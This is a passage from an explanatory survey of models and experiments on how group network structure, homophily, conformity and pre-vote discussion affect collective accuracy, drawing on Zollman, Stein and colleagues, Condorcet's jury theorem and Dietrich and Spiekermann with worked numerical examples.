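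Larger groups also benefit less from having few links. In a group of 100, somebody is nearly always hopeful enough to keep gathering evidence. With 100 people and a success rate of 50.1%, the complete network reached the right answer 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the ring 1,977.

Smaller batches increased the ring's advantage. A group needs about the same total amount of data whatever the batch size, but people who receive it in small batches reconsider more often, so they have more chances to give up during a run of bad luck. A group could therefore reduce the risk by reviewing its decision less often, without cutting any links.

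Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete network do better than the ring in this model, so Zollman may be right that it never does. But in practice the difference is often too small to detect. It also matters less than one might think from the success rates. If the new treatment cures 501 patients in 1,000 and the old one cures 500, a group that wrongly settles on the old one loses one cure per 1,000 patients. The mistake is more serious when the options differ a lot but each round brings only a few results.

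Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that we should be less confident that the effect matters in real scientific communities. They don't rule it out, because nobody knows which communities resemble the hard cases in the model.

### Other ways to keep trials going

Sharing less evidence just when evidence is scarce seems odd. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest it would be better to have some people keep testing the less promising option, or to require more data before anyone gives up on it.

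Suppose the most hopeful doctor in a complete network starts at odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the new treatment. If doctors stop using it once their belief falls below 0.5, the group wrongly gives up about one time in ten. Under a stricter standard, doctors who have started using it continue until their belief falls below 0.05. The evidence would then have to reach 190 to 1 against the treatment before the group gave up, which happens at most one time in 190 if the treatment is better. The group keeps all its links, so everyone still sees all the data. But again, more patients receive the new treatment if it is worse.

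In a 2016 model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, eight people usually chose the option with the best average results so far, but tried the other with a fixed probability. The ring earned more than the complete network when this probability was low, but less when it was higher, because the group then no longer depended on isolated members to keep the trials going. Rosenstock and colleagues compared probabilities of 5% and 35%, and found that the gap between the networks shrank at both as the better option became easier to recognise.

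People may prefer to leave this extra testing to others, because whoever tries the less promising option can expect a worse result, while everyone who hears about it benefits. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) examines how this incentive changes when each person makes several choices in a row. Someone who has two tries and benefits only from the better result does best to try both options. If the results don't depend on chance, everyone who comes later then knows which option is better.

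Stubbornness and bias can also keep trials going. The mechanisms Zollman lists in his survey include ignoring parts of the community and *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Moderate confirmation bias can help a group by delaying agreement, but strong bias can leave it permanently divided. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) evaluate several such mechanisms and warn that they can do harm when they stop a community from agreeing quickly on a successful theory. Bias is also more dangerous in people who only want to persuade others. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a model by Holman and Bruner in which scientists face such people and better-connected networks do better.

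In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compare network density with the size of the community, the strength of people's initial beliefs, the way they learn, and the weak ties between them. They find that reducing the number of links is only one way to improve accuracy, and that the gains often require a lot of resources.

Slow agreement can also cause problems outside the group. *How the structure of scientific communities could impact the public uptake* (2025) adds citizens to the scientists in Zollman's model. It starts from experiments in which people were slightly less inclined to believe a finding when scientists seemed to disagree about it.

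Zollman's scientists look for an answer that stays the same. In *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2024), the best option changes over time, and a group needs some permanent diversity because if everyone has adopted the current best option, nobody notices when another overtakes it. When change is fast enough, a network with only strong links, through which people learn quickly from each other, does little better in the long run than choosing at random. Networks that mix strong and weak links can do better.

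Scientists also share arguments, not just success rates. In a model by Borg and colleagues, which Zollman describes in his survey, scientists explore theories made up of arguments that can count against one another. Whether communication helps depends on how they share information and whether they are willing to pass on arguments against the theory they are working on. If they do, others can learn what is wrong with a theory without working on it themselves. Borg and colleagues also found that diversity was associated with success only under specific conditions.

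### Searching among many solutions

Groups often have to choose among hundreds of possible solutions, as when engineers design an engine. Modellers picture these solutions as a landscape in which similar solutions lie close together and better ones are higher up. Someone who keeps making small improvements will reach the top of a smooth landscape with one hill, but may get stuck on a low hill in a rugged landscape with many.

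Suppose ten people start at random points on a landscape of hills. A fifth of all starting points are on the slopes of the highest hill, and a point's height is unrelated to which hill it is on. If everyone immediately moves to the highest starting point, they end up on the highest hill 20% of the time. If they climb separately and compare results at the top, at least one of them finds it 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

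David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this kind of search in 2007. Each simulated person copied a neighbour who had a better solution, or otherwise tried a small change to their own. Well-connected groups improved faster at first, but groups whose members were further apart in the network found better solutions in the end.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested this prediction in an experiment with people, published in 2012. Zollman's survey lists it among the studies in which limiting information sometimes helped, but *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reports that groups in networks with shorter paths earned more, even on complex landscapes. Rosenstock and colleagues read the results of an earlier experiment by Mason, Jones and Goldstone as suggesting that less connected groups do better when the search is difficult.

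In 2016, Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic offered a way to reconcile such results. In their simulations, the best network depended on how people copied. Networks with longer paths did better when people copied whoever had the best solution, while networks with shorter paths did better when people copied the most common solution among their contacts. When people copy the most common solution, one person's discovery doesn't immediately draw in everyone else, so these groups presumably have less need of long paths to keep their search varied.

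Groups can also vary how often they talk. *Collaborative Spatial Learning* credits Bernstein, Shore and Lazer with showing that occasional communication can work better than constant contact, because people search independently in between. Letting the ten climbers compare results only at the top works the same way.

### Groups that only pool what they know

A jury cannot order new tests, and its early beliefs have no effect on what the witnesses saw. If jurors pass on all their evidence, a sparse network only delays the belief they would reach from the full evidence, and the bandit model gives no reason to prefer a sparse network. Assaad's simulations help to show that the source of the evidence makes the difference. People pass on raw results in both models, but in Assaad's they run a test every round whatever they believe, and sharing made unbiased people more accurate. However, Assaad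 averaged the results over networks of different densities, so they don't directly compare a ring with a complete network.

Zollman's result is relevant when three conditions hold: the group's beliefs determine what it investigates next, dropping an option cuts off the evidence about it, and the evidence is weak enough to mislead the group for a while. A health agency choosing which drugs to keep testing may meet all three. A citizens' assembly meets the first if its early opinions determine which experts it invites. But if evidence about a rejected option still arrives, the group can correct its mistake.

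The river committee would be in this position if it could pay for more tests and each member ordered them only while leaning toward guilt. If all five members shared everything around one table, each would put the probability of guilt at 0.38 and they would stop testing. In the ring, A, B and E would still be between 0.77 and 0.80 after one round of sharing, and would order more tests. A second round of sharing would then bring them down to 0.38 too, unless the new results pointed to guilt. The ring therefore adds one round of testing. The committee could also get that extra round while sharing around one table, by agreeing that 0.38 is too high a probability of guilt to stop at.

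The strongest-item rule creates a similar problem even when the evidence is fixed, because people stop mentioning evidence for an option once they have turned against it. But that evidence still exists, and other members can ask for it. In Assaad and Hahn's simulations of this rule, people with more neighbours ended up less divided, so the argument for fewer links from the bandit model doesn't apply here.

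## When people talk mostly to those who agree with them

People's beliefs can affect whom they talk to as well as what evidence they look for. *Homophily* is the tendency to talk to people who already hold similar beliefs. When homophily is strong, the network changes as people change their minds. Pressure from like-minded neighbours can also stop people from saying what they think.

### Choosing partners by belief

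Stein and colleagues made homophily central to their simulation *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*. Each of its 100 people has one item of evidence, some stronger than others, on whether A or B is true. A is always true, and on average about 59 people start out leaning toward it and 41 toward B. The simulation then repeats three steps:

1. **Choosing a partner.** The similarity of two people is 1 minus the difference between their beliefs. A person's chance of picking a given partner is proportional to their similarity raised to the power *h*. If *h* is 0, everyone is equally likely. The highest value is 10.
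2. **Passing on evidence.** The partner passes on up to *k* items, divided between the two sides in proportion to the partner's own belief, and picks the strongest items for each side. A partner who believes A to degree 0.8 and can send ten items sends the eight best for A and the two best for B.
3. **Updating.** The listener applies Bayes' rule to the items they didn't already have.

A run ends after 1,000 meetings in which nobody changes sides. Stein and colleagues completed 70,000 runs, 1,000 for each combination of *h* and *k*. A person's score is the fraction by which they close the gap between their starting confidence in the truth and certainty. Someone who moves from 0.4 to 0.7 closes 0.3 of a 0.6 gap, so they score one-half.

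People who start with misleading evidence gain least because they mostly meet others who lean the same way. Suppose every item has the average weight of about 0.36. If *h* is 10, someone who leans toward B initially picks another person who leans toward B 83% of the time, although such people make up only 40% of the others. The evidence they hear is genuine, but most of it is misleading. The table shows how the two sides lose contact if each hears only its own evidence. The last two columns compare the chance of picking a given person on the other side with the chance of picking a given person on one's own side.

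| Items each person has | Belief in A on each side | Relative chance, *h* = 1 | Relative chance, *h* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 and 0.41 | 0.82 | 1 in 7 |
| 2 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.65 | 1 in 74 |
| 6 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 in 9 million |

When people can pass on more items per meeting, they reach the bottom row sooner. A low limit on the number of items keeps beliefs moderate, so the two sides keep meeting. In sample runs with a high limit, the group split into two camps at opposite extremes when homophily was high, but everyone converged on the truth when it was low.

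### How much harm, and to whom

Stein and colleagues summarise the runs with regressions. The coefficients below are standardised, so −0.34 means that raising homophily by one standard deviation lowers the average gain by 0.34 standard deviations when capacity (the limit *k*) is at its average.

| | Homophily | Capacity | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.34 | +0.22 | −0.16 |
| People who start with correct evidence | −0.16 | +0.26 | −0.12 |
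| People who start with misleading evidence | −0.47 | +0.17 | −0.17 |

At average homophily, more capacity helps everyone, but the benefit shrinks as homophily rises. With the interaction included, the effect of capacity for the whole crowd is 0.22 − 0.16*z*, where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which homophily exceeds its average. The effect reaches zero when *z* is about 1.4, which is an *h* of about 9 or more if the tested values of *h* were evenly spaced from 0 to 10. People who start with misleading evidence stop benefiting earlier, when *z* is 1. Those who start with correct evidence would stop only when *z* is 2.2, beyond the range of an evenly spaced test.

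The harm named in the title therefore arises when homophily is high, and it falls mainly on the people who most need others' evidence. Even in the worst conditions, sharing usually helped the crowd on average, though much less than it could have. A straight-line regression can also miss a benefit that rises and then falls. Stein and colleagues note that moderate amounts of communication can bring large gains despite high homophily.

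### Selection and stopping

In the river inquiry, homophily can keep evidence from spreading for a long time even when everyone passes on everything they know. Suppose the five members choose partners by the same rule, with *h* at 10. A, who puts the probability of the factory's guilt at 0.95, has to hear from somebody, and so collects the other four items of evidence and moves to 0.38. The other four at first choose A less than once in 30,000 meetings. They pool their own evidence, which totals −3.5, and put the probability of guilt at 0.03. Once A has moved to 0.38, each of them chooses A about once in 200 meetings. A very long discussion would bring everyone to 0.38, but a shorter one would leave the four far too sure of their verdict, even though the full evidence supports it.

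If people mostly talk to those who agree with them, this by itself only delays the belief they would reach with all the evidence, because they can still meet people who disagree unless the two sides are completely certain of opposite answers. The division can last if people also select which evidence to share. Those who are nearly certain pass on little or no evidence for the other side, and because they always send their best items, their weaker ones may never spread. This resembles the strongest-item rule, except that people who are still in doubt send some evidence against their own view.

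Suppose someone has all 41 misleading items, with a total weight of −14.9, and meets a person who has all 59 correct ones. If *k* is 10 and the partner's ten best items weigh 0.8 each, the listener's total rises to −6.9, which still gives the truth a probability of only 0.001. The partner would pass on the same ten items at a second meeting. If the partner had passed on all 59, the listener would have become nearly certain of the truth. More capacity does harm while it drives the two sides apart, but it would help greatly if they met again.

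Stein and colleagues found mostly similar results when people sent only evidence for their own side, so the results don't depend on people's willingness to share contrary evidence. A version in which people chose which evidence to send regardless of their beliefs would test more directly how much selective sharing contributes.

The stopping rule matters most at intermediate levels of homophily. A thousand meetings is only ten per person. If the two sides have reached beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 and *h* is 3, about 1% of the misled people's meetings are with the other side. A run can then end while the misled people are still receiving correct evidence. If *h* is 10, even a thousand times as many meetings would probably not bring the two sides together.

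Stein and colleagues describe their simulated people as perfect processors of information, but these people ignore how the evidence reached them, much as listeners in Bowen and colleagues' model ignore a friend's silence. A better reasoner who had heard 41 items for B, all from like-minded partners, would wonder what the other 59 people knew. Much the same division can arise when people share opinions. In the model of *Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers*, lasting groups of like-minded people form even though everyone honestly reports what they believe.

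### When similar people know more

Homophily can also help, because the experience of someone similar may be more relevant. In *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (Aybas and Jackson, 2026), each generation chooses between a safe option and a risky one, such as going to university, whose benefit is unknown. Some people would have to pay for the risky option, and others would not. People see what their friends in the previous generation chose and whether it turned out well. A friend's success is good evidence that the option is worth its cost if the friend had to pay, but weak evidence if the friend paid nothing, because that friend could not lose.

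However, people learn nothing directly from similar friends if none of them has tried the risky option. Suppose 5% of the people in someone's own group have tried it and had to pay. A person with three friends from this group has a 14% chance of knowing at least one of them, while a person with 50 has a 92% chance. This helps explain Aybas and Jackson's finding that homophily hampers learning in sparse networks but improves it in sufficiently dense ones. They suggest that a group with little experience of an opportunity may benefit from mentors outside the group at first, and later from mentors within it.

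According to Aybas and Jackson, Lobel and Sadler found the opposite pattern in a 2016 model, with homophily more useful in sparse networks. In that model, the evidence people receive doesn't depend on what others choose. Neither benefit applies to the river inquiry, where every member asks the same question about the same factory and would interpret each piece of evidence the same way.

### Pressure to conform

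Mohseni and Williams (2019), in *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, study people who care about agreeing with their neighbours as well as about saying what they believe. At each turn, one person receives private evidence and publicly says which of two answers is true. Let *P* be their belief in an answer, *N* the share of their neighbours who currently give that answer, and *α* how much they care about the truth, from 0 to 1. The value to them of giving that answer is:

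*αP* + (1 − *α*)*N*

They give whichever answer has the higher value. Suppose someone believes to degree 0.8 that the factory is guilty, but all their neighbours say it is innocent. Saying "guilty" is worth 0.8*α*, and saying "innocent" is worth 0.2*α* + 1 − *α*, so the person will say "guilty" only if *α* is above 0.625. If their neighbours are evenly split, the pressure cancels out and the person says what they believe, as long as they care about the truth at all.

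Listeners allow for the fact that people conform, but they cannot recover what a person has hidden. To see how much is lost in a simplified case, suppose everyone starts undecided, each person's evidence is right 80% of the time, and *α* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

| What the speaker's neighbours say | Weight of "guilty" | Weight of "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly split | +1.39 | −1.39 |
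| All say "innocent" | +1.39 | −0.28 |

If the factory is guilty, the statement moves listeners an average of 0.83 toward the truth when the neighbours are split, but only 0.22 when they all say "innocent". The average is also low, at 0.15, when they all correctly say "guilty". In Mohseni and Williams's full model, where evidence varies in strength, a statement that contradicts unanimous neighbours is the most informative, because only someone with strong evidence and a strong commitment to the truth would make it. But such statements are rare, so listeners learn most on average from people whose neighbours disagree with each other.

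The shape of the network affects how often a member's neighbours disagree with each other. In a star, each outer member has only one neighbour and so always faces unanimous pressure. In a large complete network, everyone faces the same pressure from the whole group. Everyone is free to be honest when opinion is evenly divided, but if 90% of the group gives one answer, everyone faces a nine-to-one majority. In a large ring, a single dissenter frees both neighbours to say what they think. If the same 90% majority is arranged at random around the ring, 18% of members have two neighbours who give different answers.

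Mohseni and Williams simulated groups of 2 to 20 people for 100 turns, with 10,000 runs for each combination of settings. Once groups were large enough for the networks to differ, the ring did best and the star worst, in both what people believed and what they said. The complete network did better than the star but worse than other networks with fewer links. Given unlimited time, people in every network reach the truth in this model, because they can receive arbitrarily strong evidence and some care almost only about the truth.

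Sparse networks do better here for a different reason than in Zollman's simulations. In Mohseni and Williams's model, everyone hears every statement, and the links determine only whose approval people want, so without conformity the network's shape would make no difference. Removing links in a real group might reduce the pressure to conform, but it would also slow the spread of evidence, an effect the model leaves out.

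Homophily and conformity also cause harm in different ways. In the simulation by Stein and colleagues, all the evidence is sound and people share it honestly, but the two sides receive different evidence and their beliefs move apart. Under conformity, everyone hears the same statements, but each statement carries less information. Adding links between people who disagree helps with both problems, while adding links between people who agree can make both worse. Homophily and conformity are likely to be more harmful together than either is alone, because people who choose like-minded neighbours also face unanimous pressure to agree.

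### Experiments with like-minded groups

Members of real like-minded groups can still learn from each other. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019), Becker, Porter and Centola put Americans in all-Republican or all-Democratic groups and asked them factual questions with political overtones, such as how much unemployment had changed under President Obama. Participants could revise their answers after seeing others' answers from their group. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, individual answers became 35% more accurate. The two parties' answers also became more similar, although the parties never communicated.

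Averaging alone would explain some of this improvement, as in the earlier experiment with jars of sweets. Averaging can also make two parties' answers more alike on average without changing either party's mean. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that talking to one's own side must make people less accurate. Becker cautions that participants were motivated to be accurate, which may not be true of people who want to stir up controversy.

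A larger experiment found harm when like-minded people went first. In *Realtime user ratings as a strategy for combatting misinformation* (Stein, Frey and van de Rijt, 2023), 4,000 people rated political messages as true or false, one after another, in 80 groups of 25 liberals and 25 conservatives. In some groups, people saw the ratings of earlier members. When liberals and conservatives alternated, seeing these ratings raised accuracy from 64.0% to 68.5%.

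In other groups, everyone on the side that a message favoured voted before anyone on the other side. This improved accuracy for true messages that the first side tended to recognise as true. But for false messages that most people on the first side believed, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 42.1% when the message was liberal, and from 60.6% to 55.7% when it was conservative. The early votes misled people who came later, including those on the other side. The details are less certain, because the researchers' model predicted that accuracy would steadily fall and then recover along the sequence, and it did not.

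The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. Participants in Becker and colleagues' experiment exchanged numerical estimates and could revise them. In the true-or-false experiment, people voted only once, earned nothing for being right, and saw votes from a side that was often wrong about the message.

Segregation can also affect which claims reach people. In *Network segregation and the propagation of misinformation* (Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt, 2023), people in 16 networks of 96 members each passed on messages they believed to be true. Each person had six neighbours, whose politics they did not know. Eight networks mixed liberals and conservatives, and eight largely separated them. People were about equally likely to share a false message that favoured their side in both kinds of network (35.8% in the mixed ones and 36.5% in the segregated ones). But such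 messages reached 70.6% of the people whose side they favoured in segregated networks, compared with 35.5% in mixed ones.

Suppose 40% of people on the side a message favours would share it, 20% of people on the other side would, and each person who shares it reaches three new people. Among like-minded people on the favoured side, each recipient passes it to an average of 1.2 others, so it can keep spreading. In an evenly mixed network the average is 0.9, so it tends to die out. More plausible messages spread widely in both networks. As a result, the share of false messages among those passed on was 7.2 percentage points higher in segregated networks. People who disagree can therefore improve a group's evidence by not passing on weak claims, as well as by contributing evidence of their own.

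## Voting after discussion

Juries, committees and assemblies usually talk before they vote. Discussion makes their members better informed, but it also makes them more likely to be wrong on the same questions, and a majority vote works best when voters make different mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose an odd number of people vote independently, and each is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one-half. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy rises toward certainty as the group grows. If *p* is 0.8, the majority is right 94.2% of the time with five voters and 99.3% with 13.

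If independent voters are each right less than half the time, a majority vote is right even less often than a single voter. With five voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

In Condorcet's model, voters don't talk to each other. At the other extreme, the jurors in Peter Coughlan's 2000 model all learn the result of a trial vote before the real one. Janssens (2022), in *Communicate and Vote*, shows that if everyone learns everyone else's evidence and interprets it the same way, they all vote alike. The majority is then exactly as accurate as any one member, and requiring unanimity instead of a majority makes no difference.

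If 13 people each have one equally strong piece of evidence that is right 80% of the time, full discussion raises each person's accuracy from 80% to 99.3%. It doesn't change the accuracy of a majority vote, which is already 99.3% without discussion.

### Sharing some of the evidence

Between these extremes, discussion can do harm. In the earlier example, five people each have one independent item of evidence that is right 80% of the time. Now some of them share their items, and everyone takes the shared items into account. People whose items cancel out abstain, which counts as half right in the table's figures for the members' average accuracy.

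| Items shared | Average accuracy of members | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 94.2% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 92.7% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 94.2% |

If only A shares an item and it is right, A votes for the right answer. Each of the others has an item that either agrees with A's or cancels it out, so nobody votes for the wrong answer. If A's item is wrong, nobody votes for the right answer, so the verdict depends entirely on A's item.

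If A, B and C share their evidence, all three end up with the same three items and vote the same way. They are a majority, so the items D and E kept to themselves have no effect on the verdict. The members are individually more accurate than before they talked, but the majority verdict is less accurate.

### Sharing and absorbing

Dietrich and Spiekermann developed a general model of this problem. Their groups go through four steps:

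1. Each source of evidence produces a number. On average it is +1 if the first option is correct and −1 if the second is, but random noise with a standard deviation of *σ* can make it misleading.
2. Each person has a certain probability of having access to each source.
3. In the discussion, each person shares each source they have with some probability. If at least one person shares a source, everyone who lacks it has some probability of absorbing it.
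4. Everyone adds up the numbers from the sources they now have and votes for the option that the total favours. People with no sources abstain.

Sharing and absorbing are separate because some arguments are hard to put into words and others are hard to understand. A voter does best by adding up the numbers, because each number is proportional to the weight of evidence it carries. Someone with *k* sources is right with probability Φ(√*k* / *σ*), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With five sources and a *σ* of 2, this gives the limit of 86.8% for any majority.

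A group's shortfall from this limit has two parts. The *information gap* comes from evidence that nobody in the group has, and the *efficiency gap* comes from evidence that somebody has but the vote uses badly. Suppose nine people each have a 20% chance of having each of the five sources. The whole group will then lack a given source 13% of the time (0.8⁹). Someone with all the group's evidence would be right 84.9% of the time, so the information gap is about two percentage points. With 18 people, the group would lack a given source less than 2% of the time, and the information gap would nearly disappear.

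Dietrich and Spiekermann prove one jury theorem for groups that don't talk and another for groups that do. Without discussion, the majority's chance of being right approaches the limit of 86.8% as the group grows, if everyone's chance of having each source stays above about 87%. Because 0.87⁵ is about one-half, more than half of a large group above that threshold has all five sources, and these people vote alike and decide the result.

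Few real groups are so well informed. Discussion gives people a second chance to learn of each source, so the chance that they either have it at the start or absorb it from others needs to reach only the same 87%. Someone who has a 20% chance of starting with a source, and absorbs it 85% of the time if others share it, ends up with it 88% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.15). The theorem also requires that new members keep bringing up every source, so that in a large enough group somebody is almost certain to mention it. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a group that doesn't meet them may still vote well.

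### How votes waste evidence

Dietrich and Spiekermann trace the efficiency gap to three failures. One is that a vote overcounts widespread evidence, because an item that many voters have affects many votes. This happened in the example above when A, B and C shared their items.

Voting also gives better-informed members no extra weight, so A's strong evidence in the river inquiry counts no more than any other member's.

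A vote can go wrong when pieces of evidence support the right choice only in combination. Dietrich and Spiekermann adapt an example from Barelli, Bhattacharya and Siga in which a group wants to select a political candidate only if she is close to the centre. One voter has seen a sign that she is far to the left, and another has seen an equally strong sign that she is far to the right. Each would reject her on their own evidence, but together the two signs suggest she is a centrist whose position is hard to read, so the group should select her.

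Discussion reliably helps with combinations of evidence because, if nobody forgets anything, it can only increase the number of people who have all the parts of a given combination. Someone may discover new evidence during the discussion and so create a combination that others lack, but the group is no worse off than before the discovery. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's simulations, discussion also nearly always reduced the differences in how much evidence people had, since those with little could catch up. Overcounting, however, sometimes got worse.

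### When discussion lowers accuracy

The simulations used groups of nine, usually with five sources, and a million runs for each setting. Discussion made the majority more accurate in the standard cases, where all sources were equally easy to share and absorb and everyone shared a substantial part of what they had. It made the majority less accurate in some groups of four kinds:

- Members' evidence overlaps little or not at all before they talk.
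- People rarely share what they have but readily absorb what others share.
- Some sources are much easier to share than others.
- Some sources are much easier to absorb than others.

The five people with one item each belong to the first kind, since discussion could only make their vote worse or leave it unchanged. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that the standard version of Condorcet's theorem describes this kind of group. They argue that this has given discussion a bad reputation it doesn't deserve, because real voters' evidence usually overlaps and their votes are not independent even before discussion.

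Rare sharing can give one source too much influence. Suppose nine people each have a 20% chance of having each of five sources, and share each source they have only 10% of the time. Each source then has a 17% chance of being shared with the group. When the group hears any evidence, it hears only one source about two-thirds of the time. If everyone takes that source into account, it affects all nine votes, even though it may be misleading, while most of the other evidence affects only one or two.

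In all four kinds of group, a few items gain too much influence. Their influence can keep growing because an item that many people already have is more likely to come up, as in the hidden-profile experiments. There is usually no similar process that increases the best-informed people's advantage.

Dietrich and Spiekermann conjecture that discussion improves the vote from any plausible starting point if people share a lot and no source has an advantage. They exclude some artificial cases. For example, if a minority has all the evidence, the others abstain and the vote already uses all of it. Discussion could then spread only part of the evidence to the majority, who would outvote the people who have it all.

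The simulated people share evidence regardless of which side it supports. But in the river inquiry, passing on only the strongest item turned a correct four-to-one vote into a unanimous error. The general version of the model allows for such selective sharing, but the simulations don't test it, so their mostly favourable results apply to discussions where people are willing to mention evidence against their own view.

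### Voting in a network

The simulated groups discuss everything in public. In Janssens's model, people exchange evidence once with their neighbours in a network and then vote. Each person's piece of evidence is equally strong and points to the correct answer more than half the time.

If all members have the same number of neighbours, adding links makes individuals more accurate, and the majority in a very large group is almost certain to be right. Janssens obtains the same result for very large networks in which any two people are linked with the same fixed probability, if people start with no bias toward either answer. In such networks, the numbers of neighbours vary little relative to their average, so every item of evidence affects a similar share of the votes.

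In small groups, uneven links can reverse the result of a vote. Janssens gives an example in which three of five people start with correct evidence and two with misleading evidence. Only one of the three talks to anyone, and the other side persuades that person. The correct three-to-two majority becomes an incorrect one because the minority's evidence spread further.

Equal numbers of links don't rule this out either. Suppose nine people form a ring, and their items are right (R) or wrong (W) in this order:

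W W R W W R R R R

Each person votes with the majority of their own item and their two neighbours' items. Only the third person switches, because their item is correct but both neighbours' items are incorrect. This turns a correct majority of five to four into an incorrect one. If we exchange R and W, discussion turns an incorrect majority into a correct one. But when items are right more often than not, the original arrangement is more common than the exchanged one, so discussion makes the group less accurate on average. In a ring of five, no arrangement of equally strong items can reverse the majority.

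### Experts with unequal audiences

In many votes, some people have studied the question and others rely on their advice. Buechel and Mechtenberg (2016), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in Social Networks*, analyse groups in which each expert has one independent item of evidence and the non-experts have none. Each non-expert hears from at most one expert before the vote. Everyone knows the network and wants the group to choose correctly.

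The group can always make full use of the experts' evidence if the non-experts abstain. If the non-experts follow the advice they receive, an expert's evidence counts once for the expert and once more for each follower. The table shows the effect for five experts and four non-experts when each expert is right 60% of the time. The last two columns come from Buechel and Mechtenberg's experiment and cover non-experts who received a recommendation.

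| Number of non-experts who hear each expert | Majority's accuracy if all follow | Followed the advice | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 68.3% | 80% | 13% |
| 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 67.1% | 73% | 22% |
| 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 60.0% | 52% | 36% |

When followers are spread as evenly as possible among the experts, any three experts who agree still win the vote, so following advice does no harm. When two experts have two followers each, those two and their followers can outvote the other three experts. In the last network, one expert controls five of the nine votes, so the other four experts' evidence has no effect on the result.

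Non-experts in the last network have a good reason to ignore sound advice. If the other three non-experts follow it, the fourth's vote can change the result only when all four of the other experts disagree with the popular one, and then the advice has only a 23% chance of being right. Economists use the term "swing voter's curse" for this situation, in which a vote that seems sensible is a mistake whenever it can affect the result. When two experts each advise two non-experts, nobody can improve the result by changing only their own behaviour, so the group can remain in the slightly worse arrangement even if everyone reasons well.

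Buechel and Mechtenberg tested these networks with 189 participants in groups of nine, who played 40 rounds each. As the table shows, people followed a popular expert less often, as the theory predicts, but about half still did when one expert had the whole audience. Experts in that position passed on their evidence 61% of the time, compared with 80% when experts had equal audiences.

A second study used experts who were right 80% of the time and added computer-controlled "partisans" who always recommended the same option, whether or not it was correct. Non-experts couldn't tell whether their adviser was an expert or a partisan. When one adviser advised all the non-experts, the group was significantly less likely to choose the option that most experts' evidence supported than when nobody could give advice.

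In the first study, a simple comparison found no significant difference between these two networks, but there was some evidence of a difference after adjusting for how divided the experts' evidence was. The groups without advice were at a disadvantage in both studies because none of their non-experts had heard anything. Non-experts in that position still voted about 30% of the time, when abstaining would have been better. Advice can help by replacing these random votes, even though it gives one expert too much influence.

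### Chatting before a vote

In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) tested free discussion with 250 students at the University of Pittsburgh. The students judged 32 statements, half of them true. Sixteen concerned factual matters, mostly about politics, and 16 were claims by politicians that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. Participants first reported how likely they thought each statement was to be true. They then voted in groups of five, whose membership changed every round, and each earned a dollar if the majority was right. Some sessions had no communication. In the others, groups could chat by text for up to three minutes before each vote.

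Chat raised the share of correct group verdicts from 53.1% to 59.7%, but the effect depended on the statement. Burdea and Woon called a statement easy if more than 60% of people leaned toward the correct answer before the chat, and hard if fewer than 40% did. The last column below applies Condorcet's formula to the accuracy of individual votes, which is only a rough check because statements within a category differed.

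| | Individual votes correct | Group verdicts correct | Expected if votes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, no chat | 77% | 92% | 92% |
| Easy, chat | 81% | 83% | 95% |
| Medium, no chat | 52% | 52% | 54% |
| Medium, chat | 57% | 56% | 63% |
| Hard, no chat | 33% | 22% | 20% |
| Hard, chat | 44% | 44% | 39% |

Without chat, the groups were almost exactly as accurate as Condorcet's formula predicts. With chat, they were about as accurate as their individual members, as in Coughlan's model. Between 65% and 70% of votes were unanimous after a chat, compared with 15% to 20% without one. On easy statements, groups that chatted lost the benefit of having members who made different mistakes. On hard statements, most people start out wrong, so independent voting makes a group less accurate than its members. Chatting prevented that loss and also made the members more accurate.

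Burdea and Woon suggest that chat may have confused people about easy statements by raising doubts. On these statements, groups that spent more of their chat replying to one another did worse. But individual votes on easy statements were slightly more accurate with chat than without it, so confusion alone can't explain why the groups did worse. A more direct explanation is that the votes were more alike.

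The division by difficulty was exploratory, and it relies on knowing the right answers. A committee can't easily tell whether most of its members would get its question wrong. Results also varied widely between statements. Chat brought groups to 100% accuracy on the false claim that Rome hosted the 1896 Olympics, but to 0% on a true claim about public support for background checks on gun buyers.

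A few members had a large influence on the result. Other things being equal, a group was about 28 percentage points more likely to be right if its most talkative member had leaned the right way before the chat, and 27 points more likely if its most confident member had. Once Burdea and Woon accounted for these members' initial leanings, the number of members who had started out right made little difference.

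## How to arrange a deliberative body

The organisers of a discussion can affect what people have heard by the time they vote by deciding who sits with whom and who speaks when, though they can't control what evidence people bring.

### One large meeting or many small groups

*The epistemic advantages of representative deliberation* (Berger, Singer and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of arranging 169 simulated people. In the plenary, everyone joins a single meeting. In the two-tier form, people first talk in 13 cells of 13, and each cell then sends a representative to a second meeting.

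There are 500 reasons for or against a proposal. Each reason favours a random side and has a random strength, with an average of 1. The correct answer is the side with the greater total strength across all 500 reasons. Everyone starts with seven reasons and leans toward the side that the reasons they know support. At each step, one person in the plenary shares a reason with everybody, while one person in each cell shares a reason with that cell.
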